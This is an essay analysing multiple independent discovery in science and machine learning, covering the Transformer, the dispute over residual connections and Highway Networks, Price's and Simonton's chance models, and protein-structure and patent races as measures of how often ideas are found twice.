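Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook came closest to inventing the Transformer independently. Five weeks before it appeared, they published a translation network without recurrence, with position vectors and with attention in every layer of the decoder. But they used attention only to link the translation to the source sentence. They combined the words within a sentence using convolution, which mixes each word with a few neighbours. If they had used self-attention instead of convolution, their network would have been very like the Transformer.

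As far as the record shows, nobody else had the whole combination, so the Transformer is a singleton under the strict rule. The lack of a second discoverer is weak evidence that nobody else could have found it, because the paper and its code spread within weeks, leaving little time for anyone to discover it independently.

Bahdanau also admits in his letter that he had not foreseen that attention could be the core operation of a network, though when he read the Transformer paper he immediately told his colleagues that recurrent networks were dead. He and many others had known about attention since 2014 without taking that step. The Transformer came about 2.8 years after his paper. If the discovery rate was constant, a single wait of that length is compatible, at the 90% level, with an average wait of anywhere from 11 months to 54 years.

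The rate was probably not constant, since most of the missing parts appeared between 2015 and early 2017 and the field was growing fast. Given this and Gehring's near miss, a delay of a year or two without the Google team is more plausible than a delay of ten. But this estimate rests on near misses, and there was no independent second discovery to put an upper limit on the delay.

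## Residual connections: independent discovery or descent from earlier work?

Each layer of a Transformer adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input. This addition is called a residual connection, and networks with a hundred layers are very hard to train without it or a similar shortcut. Residual connections became popular through ResNet, an image-recognition network that a Microsoft team published in December 2015. Seven months earlier, a group in Switzerland had published Highway Networks, which uses nearly the same formula. The two groups may have found the idea independently, or the Microsoft team may have read the earlier paper and simplified its formula.

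### How adding the input helps

When backpropagation sends an error signal back through a deep network, each layer multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9 in each of 50 layers, the signal shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows to about 117 times its original size. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

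A residual layer computes

y = x + F(x),

where F is usually a block of two or three ordinary layers. The slope of y is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 comes from the identity path, along which x travels unchanged. Suppose that F has a slope of 0.01 in either direction. After 50 such layers the signal is somewhere between 61% (0.99⁵⁰) and 164% (1.01⁵⁰) of its original size. Without the identity path, fifty slopes of 0.01 would leave a fraction of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

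The identity path doesn't rule out shrinkage. If F had a slope of −0.1 in every layer, each factor would be 0.9 again. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, explain why this is unlikely. Applying the formula n times gives

xₙ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁),

so the gradient that reaches x₀ is the gradient at xₙ multiplied by 1 plus the slope of the whole sum. To cancel it, the sum would need a slope of −1 on every example in a training batch at once. The derivation is exact only if nothing happens to y after the addition. The 2015 ResNet replaced negative values with zero at that point. The 2016 version moved this step inside F, and the team trained a network of 1,001 layers with it.

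### ResNet and the failure of plain networks

ResNet's designers were trying to stop added layers from making networks less accurate, a problem they did not attribute to vanishing gradients. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) first trained plain networks, which have no shortcuts, on a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10. A network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on its training photographs. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

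The result is odd because the deeper network could match the shallower one if someone copied the 20 trained layers into it and let the other 36 pass on their input unchanged. Training did not find this solution or any other as good. He and colleagues considered vanishing gradients an unlikely cause because their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each layer to a standard range, and they checked that the gradients stayed at a healthy size. Training three times as long did not help. They attributed the failure to a difficulty of optimisation, guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later work.

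"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" proposed adding each block's input to the output of its layers, so that the layers have to learn only the difference between the input and the desired output. When no change is needed, the layers can learn to output zero, which should be easier than learning to reproduce the input.

On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, going from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's error from 27.9% to 28.5% but lowered a residual network's from 27.9% to 25.0%. A combination of six residual networks, including two with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet competition with an error of 3.57%. The competition counted an answer as right if the true category was among the five best guesses. By that measure, GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.66%.

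### From memory over time to depth

The idea of adding instead of replacing had a longer history in recurrent networks. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Munich, analysed the vanishing gradient in his diploma thesis of June 1991. A recurrent network applies the same layer at every time step, so learning from something 50 steps back means multiplying 50 factors. According to akmaier's summary of Schmidhuber's account, the thesis also proposed solving this problem with a connection whose weight is fixed at 1.0.

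Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built this connection into the LSTM, which they published in a journal in 1997. At the heart of an LSTM is a memory cell c, which changes at each step t by

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ,

where g is new content and i, the input gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to store. Along this path the slope of cₜ with respect to cₜ₋₁ is exactly 1, so an error can travel back over many steps without shrinking. In 1999 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate f, which multiplies cₜ₋₁ and lets the cell clear itself. A forget gate stuck at 0.9 would bring back the shrinkage to 0.5%, so they started training with the gate mostly open.

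Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, carried the scheme over from time steps to layers. A highway layer computes

y = T(x)·H(x) + (1 − T(x))·x,

where H is an ordinary layer and T, the transform gate, is a second trained layer with outputs between 0 and 1. If x is 2, H(x) is 5 and T(x) is 0.1, then y = 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3. Training starts with T close to zero, so each layer at first passes on nearly all of its input.

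The group compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on handwritten digits. They adjusted the widths so that both kinds had about the same number of weights, and searched for good training settings for each. The deeper plain networks did much worse than the shallower ones, while depth made little difference to the highway networks.

Highway Networks certainly descend from the LSTM. The two have an author in common, and the Highway Networks group names the LSTM as its inspiration. In *Training Very Deep Networks*, the full version of July 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber add that their first successful design closely resembled an LSTM block "unrolled in time" and that they later simplified it.

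### Other shortcuts, 1988 to 2015

Many researchers had connected non-adjacent layers. In 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock trained a network in which every layer fed all the later ones through trainable weights. Statisticians in the 1990s sometimes added a trained linear connection from a network's input straight to its output. Tapani Raiko, Harri Valpola and Yann LeCun used trained linear shortcuts in 2012 to make learning easier. In 2014 two groups attached extra classifiers to the middle layers to shorten the error signal's path.

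Schmidhuber holds that only a connection with weight 1.0 is residual, and that an arbitrary shortcut such as Lang and Witbrock's is not. In an online discussion of his claims, *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), the writer gwern quotes this argument and doubts it after reading the 1988 paper. The Microsoft team's experiments give Schmidhuber some support. In the 2016 paper, He and colleagues replaced the identity paths of a 110-layer network with small trained layers, and its error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 12.22%. These layers could have learned to copy their input but didn't. In a 34-layer network, though, trained shortcuts had worked slightly better than identity paths, so the distinction matters mainly in very deep networks.

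In July 2015 Nal Kalchbrenner, Ivo Danihelka and Alex Graves published the Grid LSTM, which runs LSTM memory cells through a network's layers as well as through time. Srivastava and colleagues note its similarity to their Highway Networks. That work had appeared only two months earlier, which may be too short a time for Kalchbrenner's group to have started from it, so the two groups may have had the idea independently. But both started from the LSTM, so this case shows only that more than one group could take the next step from it.

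The table shows the share of a signal that remains after 50 steps along each shortcut's direct path alone. For Highway Networks, that share depends on the bias, a number in the gate which sets the gate's initial value.

| Design | Left after 50 steps | Same idea as ResNet's? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained shortcuts (1988, 2012) | Depends on the learned weights | No, though related |
| Extra classifiers (2014) | No path of this kind | No |
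| LSTM (1997) | 100% | Same addition, across time instead of layers |
| LSTM with forget gate at 0.9 (1999) | 0.5% | Gated relative, across time |
| Highway Networks (May 2015) | 9% with a starting bias of −3, 88% with −6 | Nearly; depends on the gates |
| ResNet (December 2015) | 100% | |

### The dispute over Highway Networks

In their 2015 paper, He and colleagues describe Highway Networks as "concurrent" work and list three differences. ResNet's shortcuts have no weights, unlike highway gates. They are also always open, whereas a highway layer can shut off its shortcut. Finally, Highway Networks had not shown gains in accuracy at extreme depth, such as more than 100 layers. The published results support this last point. The best highway network on CIFAR-10 had 19 layers and an error of 7.54%, while the best run of a 110-layer ResNet with fewer weights had an error of 6.43%. ResNet's better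 accuracy is a good reason to use it, but doesn't settle who had the idea.

*Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) traces the method from Hochreiter's thesis onwards and presents ResNet as a Highway Network with its gates open. Schmidhuber has an interest in this account, since he supervised the thesis and co-wrote the papers on the LSTM and Highway Networks. François Fleuret, who belongs to neither team, similarly describes ResNet as a simplification of the highway idea in his lecture slides, *Residual networks*, which put the formulas for the two networks side by side.

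Whether the algebra supports Schmidhuber depends on which highway formula we use. The general one has two separate gates:

y = T(x)·H(x) + C(x)·x.

Setting both gates to 1 gives y = H(x) + x, which is ResNet's formula. But Srivastava and colleagues tested only the case C = 1 − T, in which the gates can't both be 1. There, T = 1 gives an ordinary layer, T = 0 gives a copy of the input, and T = ½ gives the average of H(x) and x. They say that they chose this case for simplicity and that T and C can take any form, though typically with values between 0 and 1. Their formulation therefore allowed the setting that produces ResNet, but they did not test it.

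The algebra also works in the other direction. The tested highway layer can be rearranged as

y = x + T(x)·(H(x) − x),

which is a residual layer with F(x) = T(x)·(H(x) − x). In the example above, that is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3, as before. He and colleagues described the form of F as flexible, so each formula includes the other's layer as a special case.

The strict rule for sameness also requires the method to be central to both works. The shortcut is central to both, but the gate is central only to Highway Networks. Srivastava and colleagues present the gate as an advantage over fixed connections because it lets a network send different inputs through different layers. ResNet's contribution was to show that a network without the gate can reach better results on large problems.

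The two teams still disagree about whether the gate does harm. In 2016 He and colleagues put highway-style gates into their 110-layer network and got an error of 8.70%, compared with 6.61% for plain addition. Training failed for some starting values of the gates. In *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets*, a Highway co-author writing as flukeskywalker blames design mistakes in those tests and offers code for a new comparison. If he is right, the gates were unnecessary but not harmful. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that very deep networks need some kind of shortcut, but that its particular form is not essential.

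### Did the Microsoft team already know?

Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft had read both highway papers before they published in December 2015, as their citations show. They cite the papers as evidence that plain networks get worse with depth, include the highway results in a table, and follow the July paper's way of reporting repeated runs. So by then the two projects were not independent in the sense of being unaware of each other.

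"Concurrent" could still be accurate if the team had the idea before it read those papers. Kaiming He and Jian Sun had reported the trouble with added depth in a paper first posted in December 2014, five months before Highway Networks, so they did not learn of the problem from the Swiss group. Their argument about copying a shallower network also leads to y = x + F(x) without mentioning gates or recurrent networks. But authors write such arguments after they have a working method, so this one may not reflect how the team found the idea. The team reportedly tried various ways of training deeper networks before it arrived at ResNet, which is consistent with both independent discovery and borrowing from earlier work.

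The Swiss group also drew on the Microsoft team's work. Its May paper on Highway Networks set the starting weights of its plain networks by a method that He's team at Microsoft had published in February. If the Microsoft team read the May paper as promptly, it had time to remove the gates and test the result before it entered the ImageNet competition that autumn. The dates and citations cannot settle whether residual connections came from Highway Networks or were discovered independently, but dated code or internal messages could.

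### What the case is worth as evidence

If the Microsoft team found the shortcut independently, the case is strong evidence that individuals mattered little. Without the Swiss group, the shortcut would have arrived at most seven months later. Even without Schmidhuber's line of work since 1991, the delay might have been no longer, because ResNet needs neither gates nor recurrence. If the team started from Highway Networks, the seven-month limit does not apply, and a small group of connected researchers developed the idea for 24 years before outsiders simplified it.

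Even if residual connections descended from Highway Networks, that would bear on the input thesis. It would mean that at least one other group could improve on Highway Networks within seven months of their publication, so the discovery rate for the next step was probably high. It would not show that anyone else could have invented Highway Networks.

Highway Networks came 18 years after the LSTM paper, a much longer wait, and lack of compute does not fully explain it. The group's 100-layer network for handwritten digits had roughly half a million weights, so even 400 training passes through 60,000 digits would take about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP. A desktop computer from 2000 that managed a billion operations a second could have done this in about a day, and could have tried 40 settings, as the group did in May 2015, in about five weeks.

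Few people in 2000 had a reason to try residual connections. Even the leading image network of 2012 had only eight layers. By 2014, better starting weights, fast graphics processors and large labelled datasets had made networks of 20 or 30 layers practical, and the difficulty of adding more layers became pressing. Faster hardware probably helped by making deeper networks worth pursuing. But the 152-layer version of ResNet needs less computation per image than a leading 19-layer network of 2014, using 11.3 billion multiplications and additions compared with 19.6 billion.

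This timing fits the rate version of the input thesis. A common problem became visible around the end of 2014, and two teams published remedies within about a year. But the remedies count as two discoveries only if they were independent, which nobody has shown. Anyone who lists residual connections as a multiple discovery should mark the case as doubtful and check whether the conclusion holds without it.

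## How many repeated discoveries chance alone would produce

If we count residual connections and every other case with a reasonable claim as double discoveries, chance alone would have produced some of them, even if none of the ideas was inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simple way to estimate how many.

### Price's apples

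Price imagined 1,000 people each reaching blindly for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The apples stand for ideas and the people for researchers. Nobody knows which apple the others are reaching for, so several people may choose the same one.

Any one person misses a particular apple with probability 0.999. All 1,000 people miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.368, so about 368 apples stay untouched. The other numbers come from the Poisson distribution, which applies when an event has many independent chances to happen and each chance is small:

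P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ)/k!

Here P(k) is the share of ideas with exactly k finders, and μ is the average number of finders per idea, which is 1 for Price's tree. P(k) is μ/k times P(k−1), so 368 apples have one finder, 184 have two, and about 61 have three.

The table sets these figures beside the multiples in Merton's 1961 paper, using the breakdown that later writers usually quote.

| Number of finders | Price's apples | Merton's multiples |
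|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

Merton's column adds up to 264, though the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) gives his total as 261. Price's multiples also add up to 264, but only because he happened to use 1,000 apples, so the better test is whether the proportions of twofold, threefold and larger multiples match.

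People find 632 of Price's apples, and 264 of those, or 42%, are found by more than one person. Every apple had a 37% chance of never being picked, but someone who saw only the picked apples might conclude that these discoveries had been bound to happen.

The formula also gives a quick way to check whether a list of multiples fits a single Poisson distribution, since every pair of successive counts should then give about the same μ. P(3)/P(2) = μ/3, so Merton's 179 doublets and 51 triplets give μ = 3 × 51/179, or 0.85. P(4)/P(3) = μ/4, so his triplets and 17 quadruplets give μ = 4 × 17/51, or 1.33. With so few quadruplets, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 17 cases with five or more finders are harder to explain, because Price's model predicts only four such cases.

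### Simonton's test of chance, genius and the times

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton took up Price's suggestion in the 1970s. According to *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of his summaries of his own papers, his 1978 study found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1979 he used a larger set of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare genius, chance and the *zeitgeist* (the state of knowledge and culture at the time) as explanations. He looked at how many finders each multiple had, and at whether eminent people took part in more multiples and were more often first. Chance explained the results best, followed by the zeitgeist.

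The usual breakdown of the 579 is 449 doublets, 104 triplets, 18 quadruplets and eight larger cases. Here the two checks agree closely, since 3 × 104/449 and 4 × 18/104 are both about 0.69. A fit to the whole list, including the larger cases, gives a mean of about 0.76.

If that mean is right, people missed about 47% of the ideas they could have found in the period. Simonton had already drawn a similar conclusion in 1978. He argued that discoveries are improbable enough for a large proportion to be missed entirely, so progress is largely indeterminate. He also thought luck mattered so much that the "great genius" theory was no more tenable than social determinism.

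The same result doesn't show that inventions are inevitable, though some have used it to argue that they are. In "Convergence", a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly reasons that if inventions are inevitable, their inventors should be interchangeable, and that Simonton's Poisson curve shows they are. But Price's apple pickers are interchangeable and still miss more than a third of the apples, so interchangeable inventors could also miss some inventions.

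*Convergence* also reports that more eminent scientists took part in more multiples. The physicist Lord Kelvin had a share in 30. The chapter compares discovery to a lottery in which the greatest discoverers buy many tickets. This fits the chance model if scientists can hold different numbers of tickets, but then they are no longer interchangeable, and losing someone like Kelvin would remove many of a field's chances at discovery.

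### Why a good fit proves less than it seems to

A list of multiples includes only those that historians noticed, and they are more likely to notice a discovery with five claimants than one with two. Simonton thought the lists might greatly undercount multiples with few claimants. If his list caught every triplet but only half the doublets, the true ratio of triplets to doublets would imply a mean of 0.35 instead of 0.69.

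The fit also assumes that all ideas are equally easy to find, which nobody believes. Suppose instead that the expected number of finders varies from idea to idea, with many hard ideas and a few easy ones. If it follows an exponential distribution with average m, the number of cases falls by the same factor, m/(1 + m), with each additional finder. The best-fitting value of m for Simonton's list is about 0.29. Both models have one adjustable number, and they compare as follows:

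| Number of finders | Simonton's list | Equal ideas (μ = 0.76) | Unequal ideas (m = 0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 441 | 449 |
| 3 | 104 | 112 | 101 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 | 23 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Share of ideas never found | Unknown | 47% | 78% |

The unequal model fits slightly better, though the difference depends on a handful of cases. The two models produce very different estimates of how many ideas nobody found. So we cannot learn from a list of multiples how many ideas the world missed, and we would need that number to judge whether discoveries were inevitable.

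The chance model also takes the mean as given, while the input thesis is largely about what determines the mean. In Price's picture, μ is the number of people divided by the number of apples, so it rises with researcher effort. With 3,000 people μ would be 3, only 50 of the 1,000 apples would stay on the tree, and 84% of those found would be multiples. The Poisson distribution would fit this case just as well, even though almost every discovery would be practically inevitable. A good Poisson fit therefore counts against inevitability only if the mean is low, and a low mean at one time doesn't rule out a high one later.

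Merton came close to this point in 1963, when he asked how much duplicated effort is best. He wanted enough to make a solution very likely, but not so much that the last people added hardly helped. He said he was far from solving the problem. For Price's tree, it is easy to calculate how much each added group helps. The first 1,000 people find 632 apples, the next 1,000 add 233, and a third 1,000 add only about 85.

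### Why short gaps are weak evidence

Rivals usually stop once they hear that somebody has succeeded, so repeated discoveries tend to be close together. Writers on multiples often stress this closeness, as with two telephone filings on one day or two jet engines a month apart. Some rivals stop even before anyone succeeds. *Convergence* quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions after seeing that several other authors had begun to follow the same line.

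Suppose that rivals keep working for a time w after the first discovery, until they learn of it, and then stop. No gap longer than w can appear in the record. If the discovery rate h (the chance per year that someone finds an idea not yet found) is constant, a second finder appears within the window with probability

1 − e^(−hw),

and the average gap among the cases that we can see is

1/h − w/(e^(hw) − 1).

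With a window of three months, a slow rate and a fast one give these results:

| Discovery rate h | Expected delay without the first finder | Ideas with a second finder within three months | Average observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per year | 10 years | 2.5% | 6.5 weeks |
| 2 per year | 6 months | 39% | 6.0 weeks |

The expected delays differ by a factor of 20, but the average observed gaps differ by only half a week. Both averages are close to half the window, because second discoveries that fall inside a short window are spread almost evenly across it. Telling the two averages apart with reasonable confidence would require more than 200 near-ties.

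The close pairs in machine learning had gaps of 0 to 64 days. Pairs that fall within a window of two or three months would have gaps of that size at almost any discovery rate. The rate mainly affects how many ideas are found by a second group, and measuring that requires counting the ideas found only once as well.

According to *Convergence*, the gap between the first and last discovery of a multiple has shrunk over the centuries in Simonton's data, while multiples have become more common. Faster communication would shorten the gaps even if ideas had become no easier to find and h had never changed, because rivals used to keep working for the months a letter took to arrive. The growing number of multiples is better evidence that h has risen, since faster communication alone would make them rarer. But part of that growth may only reflect more scientists making more discoveries of every kind.

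The gap between two discoveries is more informative when news of the first takes a long time to reach rivals. *Convergence* cites economist Adam Jaffe's study of American patent disputes between near-simultaneous inventors. In 45% of the cases, both sides could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70%, within a year. Clancy explains that before 2000, American patent applications generally stayed secret until the patent was granted, which could take years, and that since then the patent office has usually published them after 18 months. Rivals could therefore work for a long time without hearing of each other.

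A constant discovery rate of 1.2 per year, with no cut-off, would produce almost exactly Jaffe's two percentages. At that rate, losing the first inventor would have delayed these inventions by about ten months on average. But a dispute needs two inventors, and inventions with a low discovery rate seldom had a second inventor in time for one. Few of them appear in the sample, so the ten-month figure cannot be generalized to all inventions.

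### How far a near-tie should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a single case. It multiplies the odds that one hypothesis is right rather than another by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose that h is 2 per year by the time somebody finds the idea under the threshold version of the input thesis, and 0.1 per year under chance, whatever the state of the inputs. The probability that an idea chosen at random from a complete record has a second, independent finder within three months is then 39% under the input thesis and 2.5% under chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 16. After finding one such idea, a reader who had given the input thesis a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) should raise it to 80% (odds of 16 to 4).

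This large shift depends heavily on the assumptions. Independence is often doubtful, as with residual connections. Suppose that one in ten ideas with no independent second discoverer is still recorded as a multiple, because somebody borrowed it without saying so or a historian defined it loosely. The probabilities then become 45% and 12%, the likelihood ratio falls to 3.7, and the same reader would end up at about 48%.

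The result depends just as much on the rate assumed for chance. If chance alone would produce a rate of 0.5 per year instead of 0.1, the ratio falls from 16 to about 3.3. If it would produce a rate of 2, the ratio is exactly 1 and the near-tie favors neither explanation. A near-tie is evidence that the rate was high, but not that compute or researcher effort made it high. Testing that requires comparing rates at different levels of compute and effort.

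These calculations assume that cases are chosen at random, but the famous ones were not. Among 1,000 ideas that are each rediscovered at a rate of only 0.1 per year, about 25 will have a second finder within three months, so a writer who looks for near-ties can fill a list with them. Readers who know how the list was made should hardly change their minds, because a case selected for being a multiple was certain to be one under either hypothesis, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

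A random sample avoids this problem, but it also includes singletons, ideas without a second finder. The probability that an idea is a singleton is 61% under the input thesis and 97.5% under chance, so each one multiplies the odds on the input thesis by about 0.62. Under the original assumptions, if two of ten randomly drawn ideas are near-ties, those two multiply the odds by 254 and the eight singletons cut them by a factor of 45. Together they raise the odds on the input thesis by a factor of only about 5.7. If only one of the ten is a near-tie, the odds shift towards chance by a factor of about 4.5.

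## How often ideas are found twice, and which cases go unseen

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiples, but calculating how often multiples occur also requires the total number of discoveries they could have drawn from. Their list would be about 30% of 500 discoveries, but only about 0.3% of 50,000. To measure the frequency, researchers have to choose ideas without regard to whether they were found more than once, then check how many were.

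### Scientists, proteins, papers and patents

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, publishing the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 16% more than once. On their current project, 1.2% had already been beaten. If people are on average halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project is about double that, or 2.5%. At that rate, a scientist has a 63% chance of being beaten at least once in about 40 projects, so the answers are roughly consistent. But the respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same result.

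*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses firmer data, from biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require these biologists to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden until publication, two to six months later. A team that uploads the same protein during that time can't have copied it from the database. In 2013, for example, teams in Irvine, California, and in Leiden uploaded essentially identical models of an enzyme complex a week apart.

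Hill and Stein found 1,611 races of this kind among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, involving about 5% of the projects. In a slightly larger sample, 2.9% of projects lost a race. Clancy, who used an earlier version of the paper, mistakenly gives this figure as the share of proteins with more than one finder. The 1,611 races exclude the closest finishes, because Hill and Stein dropped any pair of structures that became public less than two weeks apart.

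Clancy also describes Painter and colleagues' study of evolutionary medicine, which applies the theory of evolution to disease. They listed the technical words in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006 and looked for new ones between 2007 and 2011. A new word usually meant somebody had borrowed a concept from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in later years, 197 (5.6%) entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Clancy guesses that 2–3% is more plausible, since one author can use a new word in two papers. Two authors can also borrow the same word for different purposes.

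Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers in medicine and biology, for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs, or about one for every 2,700 papers. However, his method could detect a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both was available. Clancy doesn't know how many papers meet these conditions. If one in a hundred does, the rate among those papers is 3.7 pairs per hundred, so the study doesn't establish how often ideas are found twice. The method also misses rivals who gave up or whose papers hardly anyone cited.

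Patent disputes give the lowest figure. Until 2013, American law generally awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival had applied earlier. The patent office settled such conflicts in a proceeding called an interference. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million patents and gets 0.02%. This leaves out second inventors who never applied for a patent.

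In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter examined about 190 famous inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions includes for their importance. He found that more than one inventor had worked on 105 of them (55%), counting serious attempts that failed and workable designs that nobody built. For 72 (38%), more than one inventor succeeded or came close. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

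Potter did not choose inventions because they had several inventors, so his percentages are real frequencies, though only for inventions that became famous. He left out plain copying, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But his standard for sameness is looser than the strict rule for machine learning methods. He lists the steam turbine as a multiple, although Gustaf de Laval's turbine of 1882 and Charles Parsons's of 1884 were different types. He also counts inventions that came years apart, whereas Hill and Stein count only races that finished within months. These differences account for some of the gap between 38% and 3%, and the importance of the inventions probably accounts for much of the rest.

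### Twenty years without the first finder

Clancy's estimate that 54–67% of dropped ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years treats the 2–3% as a yearly risk, which assumes that a project takes a year. If projects take two years, the yearly risk is about half as large, and a dropped idea is even more likely to remain unpublished.

| Chance that someone finds the idea in a given year | Still unfound after 20 years | Average wait |
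|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 years |
| 1–1.5% (2–3% over two years) | 74–82% | 66–100 years |
| 2–3% | 54–67% | 33–50 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |

The result depends a lot on how much time the 2–3% covers. In the protein data, it covers only the few months between upload and release. If that is four months, a 2.9% risk amounts to about 8.5% a year, and the chance that a protein stays unsolved for 20 years falls to 17%. The true risk may be higher, because many of the 67,297 projects were follow-up work on proteins with a known structure and could not lose a race to be first.

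The 8.5% rate, however, is an average over crowded and neglected proteins. If the rates vary as widely as in the unequal-ideas model used earlier for Simonton's list, the same average leaves about 36% of proteins unsolved after 20 years, because the neglected ones take much longer to solve. So Clancy's method, applied to one of his own sources, gives estimates from 17% to 67% for the share still unfound after 20 years. His broad point holds, since even at 17% a sizeable minority of ideas would take decades to be found again.

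### Ideas that look important beforehand

Most papers and patents are minor, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to the few important ones. In companion work that Clancy describes, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would earn, using only facts that biologists could have known before they started, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, and the most popular group drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

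Actual citations show the same pattern. Structures in a race received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. That comparison alone would be weaker evidence, because readers of one paper on a protein may find and cite the other. In a high-profile subsample, which included a race only if one team had published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 8.1% of projects lost a race. Hagstrom also found that heavily cited scientists were more likely to report that somebody had beaten them, even after he adjusted for how much they published.

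Clancy concludes from this evidence that independent discovery is common mainly among ideas that people expect to be big. As an illustration, he suggests a 10% chance each year that someone finds the idea in an important paper, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody finds it in 20 years. Nobody has measured the actual rate. He worries most about ideas that turn out to be important but did not look it beforehand, because few people are trying to find them.

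Potter doubts that such ideas are much of a risk. His list includes inventions that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiples is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he did not compare the rate for these inventions with the rate for the rest.

Backpropagation suggests why both could be partly right. Werbos's committee thought the method trivial, but once several people wanted to train networks with hidden layers, three of them found it within four years. A problem that looks important attracts rivals, and they may find the solution even if nobody would have recognised it in advance. The Transformer fits this distinction less well. Plenty of people were trying to improve machine translation in 2017, but only one group is known to have tried a network built from attention without recurrence or convolution.

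### Singletons that publication cut short

Merton's argument from foreclosure applies to these low frequencies too. A count of published duplicates is too low because it leaves out rivals who stopped when they heard of the first discovery, but this does not mean the discovery rate is high. The protein calculation already allows for foreclosure, because it measures how often a second team finishes before it can learn of the first and converts that to a yearly rate. If only 3% of projects lose a race in four months, foreclosure is hiding many later discoveries, but they would have arrived slowly.

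The protein data also show some of the hidden rivals. Hill and Stein looked for teams that had collected their X-ray measurements but not yet uploaded a structure when another team's result came out. Among projects with the necessary dates, they found 1,778 such teams, compared with 979 that lost after uploading. The teams that had not yet uploaded took 1.4 years longer from measurement to release than those that had. They were also more likely to put several structures in one paper, to use words such as "function" or "mechanism" in its title, and to use the winner's structure as a template. Readers would probably mistake the resulting papers for follow-up work, although the teams had started independently.

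Even these 1,778 include only teams that carried on. Getting from measurement to upload typically takes one to two years, three to six times as long as a four-month wait for release. If teams lost at a steady rate, there should have been three to six times as many early losers as late ones, but there were fewer than twice as many. Some of the missing teams may have given up, though the steady rate is an assumption.

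In 2000, the American patent office began publishing applications earlier, which provides a different test. If news of an invention stops rivals, earlier news should reduce the number of repeats. Clancy reports that Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change, and found that later applications overlapping with a pending one fell by 5–15%. This suggests that earlier news deterred some rivals, but most of the overlap continued. Inventors may not have read the published applications, which are hard to search, so scientists who follow their field's journals could react more strongly.

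A better test of Merton's claim would use records made before publication. Merton pointed to scientists' diaries, letters and notebooks, and described the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, an American organisation that helped funders avoid paying for the same research twice. With a register of funded projects, a historian could list everyone working on a problem on the day somebody published the solution, then see how many were close, how many changed direction and how many stopped. A historian could also study scientific communities that could not hear of each other's results, as happened during wars.

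### Counting multiples in machine learning

These frequencies all come from other fields and transfer poorly to machine learning. Hill and Stein give three reasons races are hard to identify in most fields: the questions are open-ended, nobody has an objective measure of how similar two projects are, and people who lose often abandon their work without publishing. All three apply to machine learning. For example, two teams that want a faster language model can succeed in unrelated ways, whereas two teams working on the same protein are trying to find the same structure.

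A census could begin with a few hundred papers on new methods, drawn at random from one year's submissions to a large conference. The International Conference on Learning Representations would suit this because it publishes rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. Its deadline also helps, because two teams that submit the same method by the same date, without having posted it earlier, are in much the same position as the teams in Irvine and Leiden.

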